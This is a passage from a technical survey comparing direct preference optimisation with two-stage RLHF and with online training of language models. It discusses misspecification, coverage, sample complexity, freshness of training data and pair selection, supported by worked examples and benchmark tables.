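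Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in every later pass with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. The methods differed in quality only after repeated passes. After one pass, DPO had already lowered the likelihood of the chosen answers more than SquaredPO had, but the two scored almost the same on general benchmarks, with 7.925 for DPO and 7.924 for SquaredPO on MT-Bench. None of the methods improved the summaries much, and the experiments used standard DPO settings that were not tuned for SquaredPO. On this evidence, SquaredPO mainly protects against training for too long, and a developer who stops DPO after one pass would gain little from switching.

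## When a separate reward model learns more from the same comparisons

Fitting a reward model to preference pairs adds no information to them, because everything the model learns about labellers' preferences comes from the pairs. The new answers that the language model writes during training add none either, because the reward model labels them, not a person. This fits a general result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about their source. The two-stage route therefore looks needlessly indirect compared with DPO.

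Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under certain conditions, training a separate reward model and then applying reinforcement learning produces the same policy as direct preference optimisation, however few pairs there are and whichever answers they cover. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of scoring functions. Both methods then learn the same scores, and reinforcement learning only converts the reward model's scores into a policy. As before, this assumes exact optimisation and a network that can represent the policies involved.

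Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint, so the main condition seems close to normal practice. Yet the two-stage route did better when Swamy and colleagues compared the routes on the Reddit summarisation task of Stiennon and colleagues. They used Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and trained the reward model and the DPO policy on the same 92,900 pairs, from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. For the second stage they used online DPO instead of PPO. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The optimiser, its settings and the number of updates were the same as for ordinary DPO, so only the training pairs differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used a smaller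 dataset.

At least one of the conditions must fail in practice. The networks may be unable to represent the right reward or policy, or learning the reward may take a different amount of data than learning the policy.

### When one of the two models is too weak

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analysed misspecified models, which cannot represent the truth under any setting of their parameters. They assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and judged each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

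| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

An example with three answers shows why a weak policy hurts DPO more. Two answers are good, with a reward of 12 each, and one is bad, with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer with probability 1/3, and β is 1. The policy has so few parameters that the bad answer's log-probability is always halfway between the good answers' log-probabilities, which can differ by at most 4. Making one good answer more likely than the bad one therefore makes the other less likely than the bad one.

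| Policy | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answer | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 8.00 |
| Best policy with the restriction | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 9.93 |
| Best policy without it | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 11.59 |

DPO returns the reference policy. Labellers split evenly between the good answers and almost always prefer either of them to the bad one. The restricted policy can predict one of those strong preferences only by getting the other backwards, and the DPO loss is lowest when the policy predicts a tie for every pair. Two-stage RLHF first learns the true rewards and then finds the best available policy, which makes the second good answer less likely in order to make the bad one rarer. Minimising the DPO loss doesn't produce this policy because the loss measures errors in predicting labellers' preferences, and this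 policy predicts some of them very badly. Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO also stays at the reference policy here, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the true objective.

The restriction could instead apply to the reward model, so that the bad answer's score is always the average of the two good answers' scores. The best fit then gives all three answers the same score. Reinforcement learning has no difference in reward to optimise, so the two-stage route returns the reference policy. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, reaches the optimum.

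If the reward model and the policy are both too weak but can represent the same scoring functions, the two routes again do equally well, and online DPO can do better than either. Shi and colleagues show this by changing the rewards in the example to 24, 12 and 0 and restricting both models. Ordinary DPO then gives the best answer 59% of the time, and online DPO gives it 87% of the time. In the fixed dataset, comparisons between the second answer and the worst one raise the second answer's probability, which holds back the best one. Online DPO produces fewer of these comparisons as the policy moves towards the best answer. When one model is more flexible than the other, either route can give the better policy. A more flexible reward model can even lead to a worse policy, because the policy can't make proper use of the better scores.

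Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage route did better than online DPO with a weak policy and a perfect reward, but worse with a fully trained policy and a weak reward model. It also did worse when both were weakened, which they attributed to the reward model being the weaker of the two. These runs used a regression loss instead of PPO for stability. Because the "perfect reward" was the scorer itself, the first result shows how well a policy can do when given the right reward, but not how hard that reward is to learn.

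### The mix of pairs can change the answer

A weak policy has another consequence for DPO, which Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analysed. With unlimited votes, DPO picks the implicit reward that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) × KL(true vote shares ‖ predicted vote shares), summed over all pairs of answers y and y′,

where n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares the two answers. If the policy can express the true reward, every term can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts decide which preferences the policy gets right and which it sacrifices.

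Their example has the same reward gaps as answers A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ), so raising the probability of B lowers that of C. The table shows the worked example for β = 1.

| Training | θ | A | B | C | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
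|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B and C | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and C | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true rewards | −1.0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

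The labellers and their preferences are the same in every row. When most pairs compare A with B, DPO correctly learns that B is better than A, but the shared parameter also lowers the probability of C, the best answer, from 33% to 9%. The average reward then falls below that of the reference policy. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot do worse than the reference policy, because that policy is always one of its options.

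This failure is more basic than likelihood displacement. The bad policy is the exact minimum of the loss, so neither more data nor a better optimiser would prevent it. Missing answers don't cause it either, because the reference policy gives all three answers equally often. A real language model has far more than one parameter, and we can't tell from this example how often its parameters conflict in this way.

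Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of every answer in the dataset:

L = −log σ(Δ + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)) + λ |average of δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)|²,

where Δ is the usual gap between implicit rewards and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra numbers can account for preferences that the policy is unable to express. Without the penalty they could account for every preference, and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty limits them to changes in reward that would not alter the first step of reinforcement learning from the reference policy.

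In the example, the penalty forces B and C to have the same δ and leaves A's free. Setting θ to −0.5 and δ for B and C 1.5 higher than for A reproduces all the true gaps, so AuxDPO finds the same policy whatever the mix of pairs. That policy scores 1.12, slightly below the two-stage optimum of 1.15, because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large β, when the policy stays close to the reference.

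AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons that Gopalan and colleagues ran, with three models, two benchmarks and training data from either the benchmark itself or UltraFeedback. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. But the main results compare AuxDPO only with DPO and two DPO variants, so they don't show whether AuxDPO matches two-stage RLHF on language models.

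### A policy has to value unfinished answers

Even when both networks are large enough, they have different things to learn. A reward model scores only finished answers, but a policy has to know how promising each partial answer is, because it chooses one token at a time. Shi and colleagues express the optimal policy in these terms. At each step it gives a token a probability proportional to

π_ref(token) × exp(q(token)/β).

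If the token ends the answer, q is simply the reward. Otherwise it depends on everything that could follow:

q(token) = β log Σ π_ref(s) exp(q(s)/β), summed over all possible next tokens s.

Suppose the prompt offers someone a cup of tea, and the answer has two words. Labellers care only about politeness, so an answer has a reward of 2 if it ends in "please" and 0 otherwise. The reference policy is equally likely to start with "Yes" or "Sure", but much more likely to add "please" after "Yes". With β = 1, the values are as follows.

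| First word | Chance that "please" follows | q | Reference probability | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 1.91 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Sure | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The reward model only needs to check the last word. The policy also needs a value for every possible first word, even though labellers don't care which one is used. These values depend on the reference policy as well as on labellers' preferences. The number of partial answers to value grows very quickly as answers get longer.

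The difference helps explain why a small reward model can train a large policy, as it did for InstructGPT. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as ones of the same size, and larger ones were not clearly better.

### How many comparisons each route needs

A simple reward should take fewer examples to learn than a complicated set of values. Shi and colleagues proved a version of this for a task with two-token answers, where each token has d numerical features and the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. They measured error as the average squared difference between estimated and true reward gaps over the n pairs in the dataset. Leaving out constants, the error of a reward model that may use only k features is at most about (k log d)/n. For DPO, the error is at least about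 d/n once n is larger than roughly d², no matter how the policy is fitted. The first token's value in DPO includes what the reference policy is likely to write next, which can depend on all d features.

With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 10 matter, d/n is 1,000/n and (k log d)/n is about 69/n, so DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. The reward model's advantage shrinks if more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from Yao and colleagues that a good reward model can be built on 4% to 8% of a network's features. At 5%, k is 50 and the ratio drops to about 3.

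The proof also relies on an impractical search, because finding the best 10 features out of 1,000 means searching through an enormous number of combinations. Penalising the size of the weights is faster but has a weaker guarantee, with an error bound of √(k log d/n).

| Comparisons | DPO, at least | Reward model, best k features | Reward model, faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0010 | 0.00007 | 0.0083 |
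| 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.000007 | 0.0026 |

The maximum error guaranteed for the faster method is higher than DPO's minimum error wherever that minimum applies. The faster method may do better in practice, but the theorem proves an advantage only for the slow search. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method, and would share the advantage only if neural networks tend to settle on a few relevant features by themselves. The difference also depends on the token-by-token structure. Shi and colleagues point out that it disappears in a simpler linear model that treats a whole answer as one choice.

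Their experiment with GPT-2 large somewhat supports the idea that ordinary training benefits too. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, once with labels for which answer was better and once with labels for which was safer. Every model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model began to outperform DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. The researchers used the same settings for both methods, except that the reward model made extra passes over the largest safety dataset, but they did not tune those settings extensively.

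In the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, the gap in win rate was roughly constant across dataset sizes. Their explanation predicts that the gap would close with enough data, because the comparisons would then determine the right policy directly. They conclude that closing it in summarisation would take far more pairs than the dataset contains. Neither study gives a number of comparisons at which a developer could safely skip the reward model.

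### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues considered several other explanations for the gap before settling on their own. The table gives the evidence they set against each.

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The two-stage route simply trains for longer | The gap remained when DPO made a second pass through its data to match the number of updates |
| DPO keeps the policy less close to the reference | Both routes used the same loss and the same kind of regularisation |
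| Extra answers make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the data for the second stage, with new prompts, barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The second stage still improved the DPO policy when all the original pairs came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

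None of these tests rules an explanation out completely, as the researchers acknowledge. Poor dataset coverage, for example, probably accounts for some of the gap in other studies. But a reward model trained on exactly the same pairs as a finished DPO policy could improve that policy further, with no new human labels. This makes it unlikely that DPO had already extracted everything from the pairs.

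Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. The first stage finds a simple reward that fits the pairs. The second stage only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. This resolves the puzzle about information, because the reward model adds the assumption that the true reward is simple, and a correct assumption can make up for missing data.

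If this is right, the two-stage route should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, so there was almost no sequence of choices to plan. The second stage improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the second task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches the words of a human-written one, in order. A perfect judge would have to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The second stage brought no improvement on this task. A second pass through the data raised DPO's score slightly, so DPO had not already reached a ceiling.

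Both predictions came true, but the results could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave too little room for any method to improve. That test also used labels from GPT-4o instead of humans, and GPT-4o also wrote the summaries and judged the results. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model did not have access to the human summary, so its scores may just have been poor, and almost any theory predicts that a poor reward model won't help.

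The main comparison also has weaknesses. The policy wrote all its new summaries in one batch before the second stage, so the experiment provides little evidence about PPO, where the policy learns from its latest answers. The reward model trained with a learning rate ten times higher than DPO's. Swamy and colleagues had chosen the low rate because it produced better DPO policies, but a different rate might have made DPO better at judging summaries. All the evidence comes from one summarisation dataset and models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

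### How well implicit rewards judge new answers

A DPO policy can also be used to judge answers, because its implicit reward gives each one a score. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring held-out pairs: an explicit reward model, the summed token log-probabilities of a model trained with the same loss, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities. The explicit model was the most accurate and DPO's reward the least. The order was the same when each method was used to pick the best of many new summaries. Moving from one score to a sum over tokens reduced accuracy, and subtracting the reference policy's log-probabilities reduced it further.

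*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested explicit and implicit reward models on unfamiliar data, using Gemma 2B. In one test, the models learned from comparisons of Reddit summaries and then judged summaries of news articles. In another, they learned from UltraFeedback and judged answers that Llama 3 8B had written before and after its own preference training. The explicit reward model was consistently more accurate in both tests.

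*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) traces the difference to the way each reward depends on particular words. The effect is easiest to see if training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the network's internal states fixed. In an explicit reward model, a training step on a chosen answer raises the scores of other answers with similar internal states, even if their wording differs. In a language model, the effect of training on token u on the log-probability of token v also depends on a factor

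1[u = v] − p(u) − p(v) + Σ p(s)², summed over all tokens s,

where 1[u = v] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and p gives the model's probabilities. This is the simplest version, with the same internal state in both places. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4, "Sure" 0.4 and "No" 0.2. Training on "Yes" has a factor of 0.56 for "Yes" itself and −0.44 for "Sure". An answer that means the same thing loses implicit reward because it uses a different word.

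The paper also analyses judges that read an answer and then output "Yes" or "No". The corresponding factor for a chosen answer always lies between 0 and 2, because the verdict token is the same whatever words the answer contains. Training on one good answer therefore tends to raise the scores of similar ones, as it does for an explicit reward model. This suggests that the weakness comes from scoring an answer by its own token probabilities, and that language models can otherwise judge answers well.

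This account competes with the one from Swamy and colleagues. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* disputes the idea that implicit rewards do worse because writing is harder than judging. The implicit reward depends only on how far an answer's probability has changed from the reference policy. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion and leaves the wrong answers alone, the implicit reward ranks the correct answer first. The model will still almost never write that answer, so a language model can learn to judge in this way without learning to write. Both accounts may explain part of the gap, because writing well depends on the values of partial answers and judging new answers depends on sensitivity to wording.

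A less accurate implicit reward doesn't always lead to a worse policy. Rafailov and colleagues tested policies trained on Reddit posts by having them summarise news articles, much like the first test of unfamiliar data above. When both policies always chose the most likely token, GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the PPO policy. With slightly more random sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO did better even though PPO had also used extra unlabelled Reddit posts. The result depends on how well that PPO run was tuned, but it shows that a separate reward model's advantage in judging answers can be lost by the time the policy writes its own.

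## Training on a fixed dataset or on fresh answers from the model

PPO and standard DPO differ in both the loss and the source of the answers, so when DPO does worse, either difference could be responsible. PPO is hard to run on a fixed dataset because its update assumes recent samples. The DPO loss can be computed on answers from any source, so researchers can keep the loss the same and change only the source of the answers.

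### From offline to online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues built a training loop in which a single number, s, sets how fresh the answers are. One copy of the policy, the generator, writes answers, and a second copy, the learner, trains on them.

1. The generator writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores the answers, or a program checks whether they are correct.
3. A better and a worse answer to each prompt become a preference pair. With a reward model, these are the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. With a program, they are a random correct answer and a random incorrect one.
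4. The learner takes one training step on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. After every s steps, the software copies the learner's weights into the generator.

| Version | Value of s | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 1 | The current policy |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 to 100 | A policy at most s steps old |
| Iterative DPO | One full pass through the data | The policy at the end of the previous pass |
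| Offline DPO | Infinite | The starting model |

Many public datasets contain answers from other models, so offline training often begins further from the policy than the last row suggests. Xu and colleagues also compared PPO with iterative DPO, which comes in two forms. In the version that Kim, Bai and colleagues describe, the latest policy becomes the reference policy for the next round, so the policy can gradually move further from the starting model. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) keep the original reference policy throughout.

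DPO can't train on new answers until someone or something labels them. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers normally use a reward model, an AI judge or a program that checks answers. Unless a program can do the job, they have to train or borrow a scoring model. Online DPO then loses one of DPO's main advantages, although it still needs no value network.

### How well the data cover the policy's answers

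Coverage is how well a dataset includes the answers that a policy might give. It is measured by dividing the policy's probability for each answer by that answer's probability in the data, and taking the largest ratio. A low ratio means good coverage.

Suppose the starting policy gives the best answer to a prompt once in 1,000 tries, while the optimal policy gives it half the time. The table shows what happens if each round collects 1,000 pairs from the latest policy and training raises the answer's probability between rounds.

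| Round | Probability of the best answer | Pairs that include it | Coverage ratio for the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 500 |
| 2 | 2% | 40 | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 438 | 2 |

An offline method has only two pairs from which to learn about the best answer, whereas an online one soon has hundreds. Kim, Bai and colleagues show how this affects a DPO update in a simplified setting where training on one answer doesn't affect others. The change in an answer's implicit reward is proportional to how often the answer appears in the data, multiplied by the amount by which its actual win rate exceeds the win rate the policy predicts. For example, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons becomes more probable if the policy predicts 60%, and less probable if it predicts 90%.

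Kim, Yun and colleagues calculated how many labelled pairs offline and online training need to bring the error in a simple linear policy's parameters down to ε. Leaving out constants and a coverage factor common to both, training on a fixed dataset from the starting policy takes at least 1/ε² pairs, while online DPO takes log(1/ε). For an error of 0.01, these come to 10,000 and 4.6. Each online batch also has to be large enough to include some good answers. In the example, a first batch of 100 pairs would miss the best answer 82% of the time.

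The fast rate can only apply while poor coverage is the main obstacle, because estimating a vote share to within 1 percentage point takes thousands of votes, even with the best choice of pairs. The theory also assumes that the labels follow the true preferences, but when a reward model supplies the labels, scoring more answers doesn't correct its mistakes. The same paper describes another way to improve coverage besides fresh sampling, a sampler that mixes the policy's answers with pairs chosen in advance to be informative, and proves that it converges in two rounds.

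### Why the two routes need different coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO needs global coverage, which means that the ratio has an upper limit for every possible policy. Two-stage RLHF needs only local coverage, a limit for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. They assume that the reference policy wrote the answers in the dataset. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on those answers, the shortfall from the best possible objective is at most proportional to

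C_global × √ε for DPO, and C_local × √ε for two-stage RLHF,

where each C is the largest ratio that the condition allows. C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller.

This is because reinforcement learning measures its KL penalty on the policy's own answers, while DPO restrains the policy only on answers in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two equally good answers half the time and never gives a third. The correct implicit rewards for the first two are 0, but DPO learns −0.1 for both. This small error leaves the preference loss at its minimum, because the difference between the two rewards is still correct. With β = 0.1, however, it lowers the probability of each answer from 0.5 to 0.18, and the third answer gets the remaining 63%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, because the reference never gives the third answer.

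Unlike the similar example from Xu and colleagues, this one does not rely on unanimous labels, which makes it harder to dismiss, but it needs a reference probability of exactly zero. Real language models give every answer some probability, so for them the two routes differ only in degree. Song and colleagues also have to assume that the reward model's scores have a limit, because an infinite score for the third answer would make the two-stage route fail too. They consider this realistic, since developers often clip or normalise scores. If the scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the two-stage policy is at most 2R/β. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, that is 40 nats, which still allows a policy very different from the reference.

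Poor coverage doesn't always make DPO fail, because a network can extrapolate. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, A, B and C, where B is halfway between the other two in the policy's representation. Suppose their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the data compares only A and B. If the policy can make B more likely than A only by making C more likely than B by the same ratio, DPO with β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. This is the optimal policy, even though C is not in the data and B, which usually wins the comparisons, has become less likely. But if C were the worst answer, the data would be the same, so DPO would still train the policy to give C 67% of the time.

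Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds a KL penalty, measured on fresh answers from the model, to the ordinary DPO loss. The fresh answers need no labels, so there is no reward model, but the policy must generate text during training. HyPO was tested on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models.

| Model and method | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
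| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Part of the benefit of fresh answers therefore comes from using them to measure how far the model has drifted, which requires no new judgements of their quality. HyPO's win rates were still below published results for PPO on this task. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before either kind of training, 8.09 after HyPO and 7.75 after DPO, so on that test HyPO mainly avoided the drop in score that came with DPO.

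### Five explanations that fell short

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared training on fixed and fresh answers in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used the same loss for both: IPO, the variant of DPO with a finite target for the gap. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human raters. The researchers trained the offline policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label new answers. This smaller model and the policies each had 770 million parameters.

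At the same KL divergence, online training generally produced better answers, and its best policy beat the best offline policy on all four datasets. The researchers tried several settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so tuning doesn't explain the gap. They then tested five other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on one dataset |
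| The dataset's answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Barely better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are poor judges | Compare their accuracy on pairs with the quality of their answers | Little correlation |
| The loss compares two answers | Fine-tune on the better answer of each pair instead | The gap mostly remained |
| The policies are too small | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

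The shuffling test is the most informative. The offline run used the same answers and labels as the online run, and only their order was different. A more accurate labeller therefore can't account for the whole gap, and neither can the explanation from Swamy and colleagues that judging is easier to learn than writing. The shuffled run lacked answers that matched the policy at each point in training. The match doesn't have to be exact, because a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

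Tang and colleagues also looked for better offline data. Pairs with one answer from a partly trained policy and one from a fully trained policy differed clearly in quality but did not help. Performance improved when at least one answer came from the starting model, so that the data matched the first steps of training well. This fits the large gain that Swamy and colleagues got from a single batch of new summaries.

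Offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with slightly below 50% for online policies, but the online policies wrote better answers. The models were small and old even for 2024. When they were fine-tuned on better answers, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, which weakened the case against coverage. How much fresh answers matter seems to depend partly on the loss.

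### When fresh answers matter most

It also matters how often the model already produces the best answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial rewards based on answer length. In one task the shortest answers were best, so the policy had to move far from its usual behaviour. In another, the best answers were of average length for the dataset, which the reference policy already produced often.

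One experiment with PPO varied how many answers the policy wrote at a time, from 64 to 256, while each update always used 64. With 256 answers, the last of the four updates learns from answers written by the policy as it was three updates earlier. Smaller, fresher batches worked better when the task rewarded short answers, but freshness made almost no difference when it rewarded answers of average length. The advantage of fresh answers was even clearer in a third task, which also rewarded short answers but used preference data that overlapped little with the reference policy.

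Updating several times on the same answers did less harm than training on answers from an earlier version of the model. PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each answer as with one, probably because of its clipping. Fine-tuning on the best sampled answers, which has no clipping, improved with a second update on the same answers but got worse with many more.

Tajwar and colleagues also separated the effect of fresh answers from the effect of the loss. When the policy had to move far from its starting point, offline DPO beat fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, so lowering the probability of rejected answers helped even with old data. Online DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO, which suggests that the benefits of fresh answers and of the DPO loss add up. They caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO, and the reward used here, for length, is much simpler than human preferences.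 In a more realistic test, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model in place of human judges, fresher answers again led to higher rewards.

### The same model at every level of freshness

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta made the most direct comparison. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt. For chat, they used 1,000 real user prompts and scored the answers with a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B. For mathematics, a program checked final answers against the correct ones. The reward model and the program also labelled the data for the offline runs, so the comparison did not include labels from people.

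AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, here with a correction for length. Arena-Hard uses harder requests. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100, and a dash means no run used that setting.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
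| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | – | – | – | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 49.8 | – | – |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

The source of the answers mattered far more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. Switching from offline to online DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 30 points with one judge and 22 with the other. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changed it by 8 and 5 points, and GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. In mathematics, the differences between online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO were about as large as the standard errors.

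The answers did not have to come from the latest policy. In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. In chat, training was too unstable at that interval, which amounted to more than three passes through the 1,000 prompts.

In the mathematics experiments, the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference policy along with the generator, while the offline run kept it fixed. Some of the five-point gap on Math500 may therefore come from a looser KL penalty. The chat runs all kept the reference fixed, so this doesn't affect the larger gap in the chat results. All the runs started from the same model, which had already been through preference training.

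Online DPO was not always stable either. In mathematics, training with a fixed reference model sometimes made answers collapse to very short ones. The starting model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, and training exaggerated this pattern. In chat, answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher, so the researchers chose checkpoints using a score that corrected for length. Some DPO runs also diverged suddenly, but this happened less often when the researchers raised epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that damps updates when gradients are tiny.

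Fresh answers did not make up for a narrow range of prompts. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both chat and maths prompts raised it to 57.3%.

### The cost of generating answers

Online DPO and GRPO both require the model to generate answers throughout training, and these must then be scored. Online DPO needs less computation after that step because it trains on two answers per prompt, while GRPO trains on the whole group, which was eight in the main runs. Discarding the other answers seems to do little harm, since results barely changed when Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer with every incorrect one.

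Semi-online training makes generation easier to organise because the generator stays the same for s steps, so it can answer all the prompts for that interval in parallel while the learner trains. The benefit grows with model size, since generation takes more compute in larger models. Some of the generated answers are still wasted, because a prompt whose answers are all correct or all incorrect yields no pair. In the run that combined mathematics and chat, this happened with about half of the mathematics prompts.

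### Choosing prompts, answers and pairs

PPO and online DPO can use prompts without labelled answers, unlike standard DPO. A small set of prompts can be enough, since the chat gains above came from 1,000.

Standard DPO has the advantage with answers from other models, because it can learn directly from a comparison between two answers that the policy would never have written. PPO can use such a comparison only to train the reward model. Kim, Bai and colleagues found in a simplified model that more high-quality answers in the data strengthen the gradient. This need not contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training on answers from their best policy failed. Both answers in each of those pairs came from the strong policy, so the data contained no comparison with what the weaker model was likely to write.

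DPO can work better when the most difficult pairs are left out of the training data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained DPO models on one half of a dataset and used their loss on each pair in the other half to measure its difficulty. The same pairs were difficult for different models. Dropping the most difficult half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval by 9% to 16% compared with ordinary DPO. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. In tests on a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

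Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not simply mislabelled, because swapping the labels on the hardest 40% did not help. But swapping wouldn't help with near-ties either, since neither label on such a pair is reliable. The method also requires six extra training runs, each on half the data, which is equivalent to three full passes.

For online DPO, elaborate selection of training pairs seems to matter less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with a method that first picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then picks answer pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, the method brought no consistent gain in win rate. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. The paper's explanation is that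 fresh answers from a capable model are already varied and relevant enough.

Selection did help in one case, when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, but it hardly changed with selected pairs. The stronger models showed much smaller differences. The study tested only one selection method, so a more efficient or better one might still be worthwhile.

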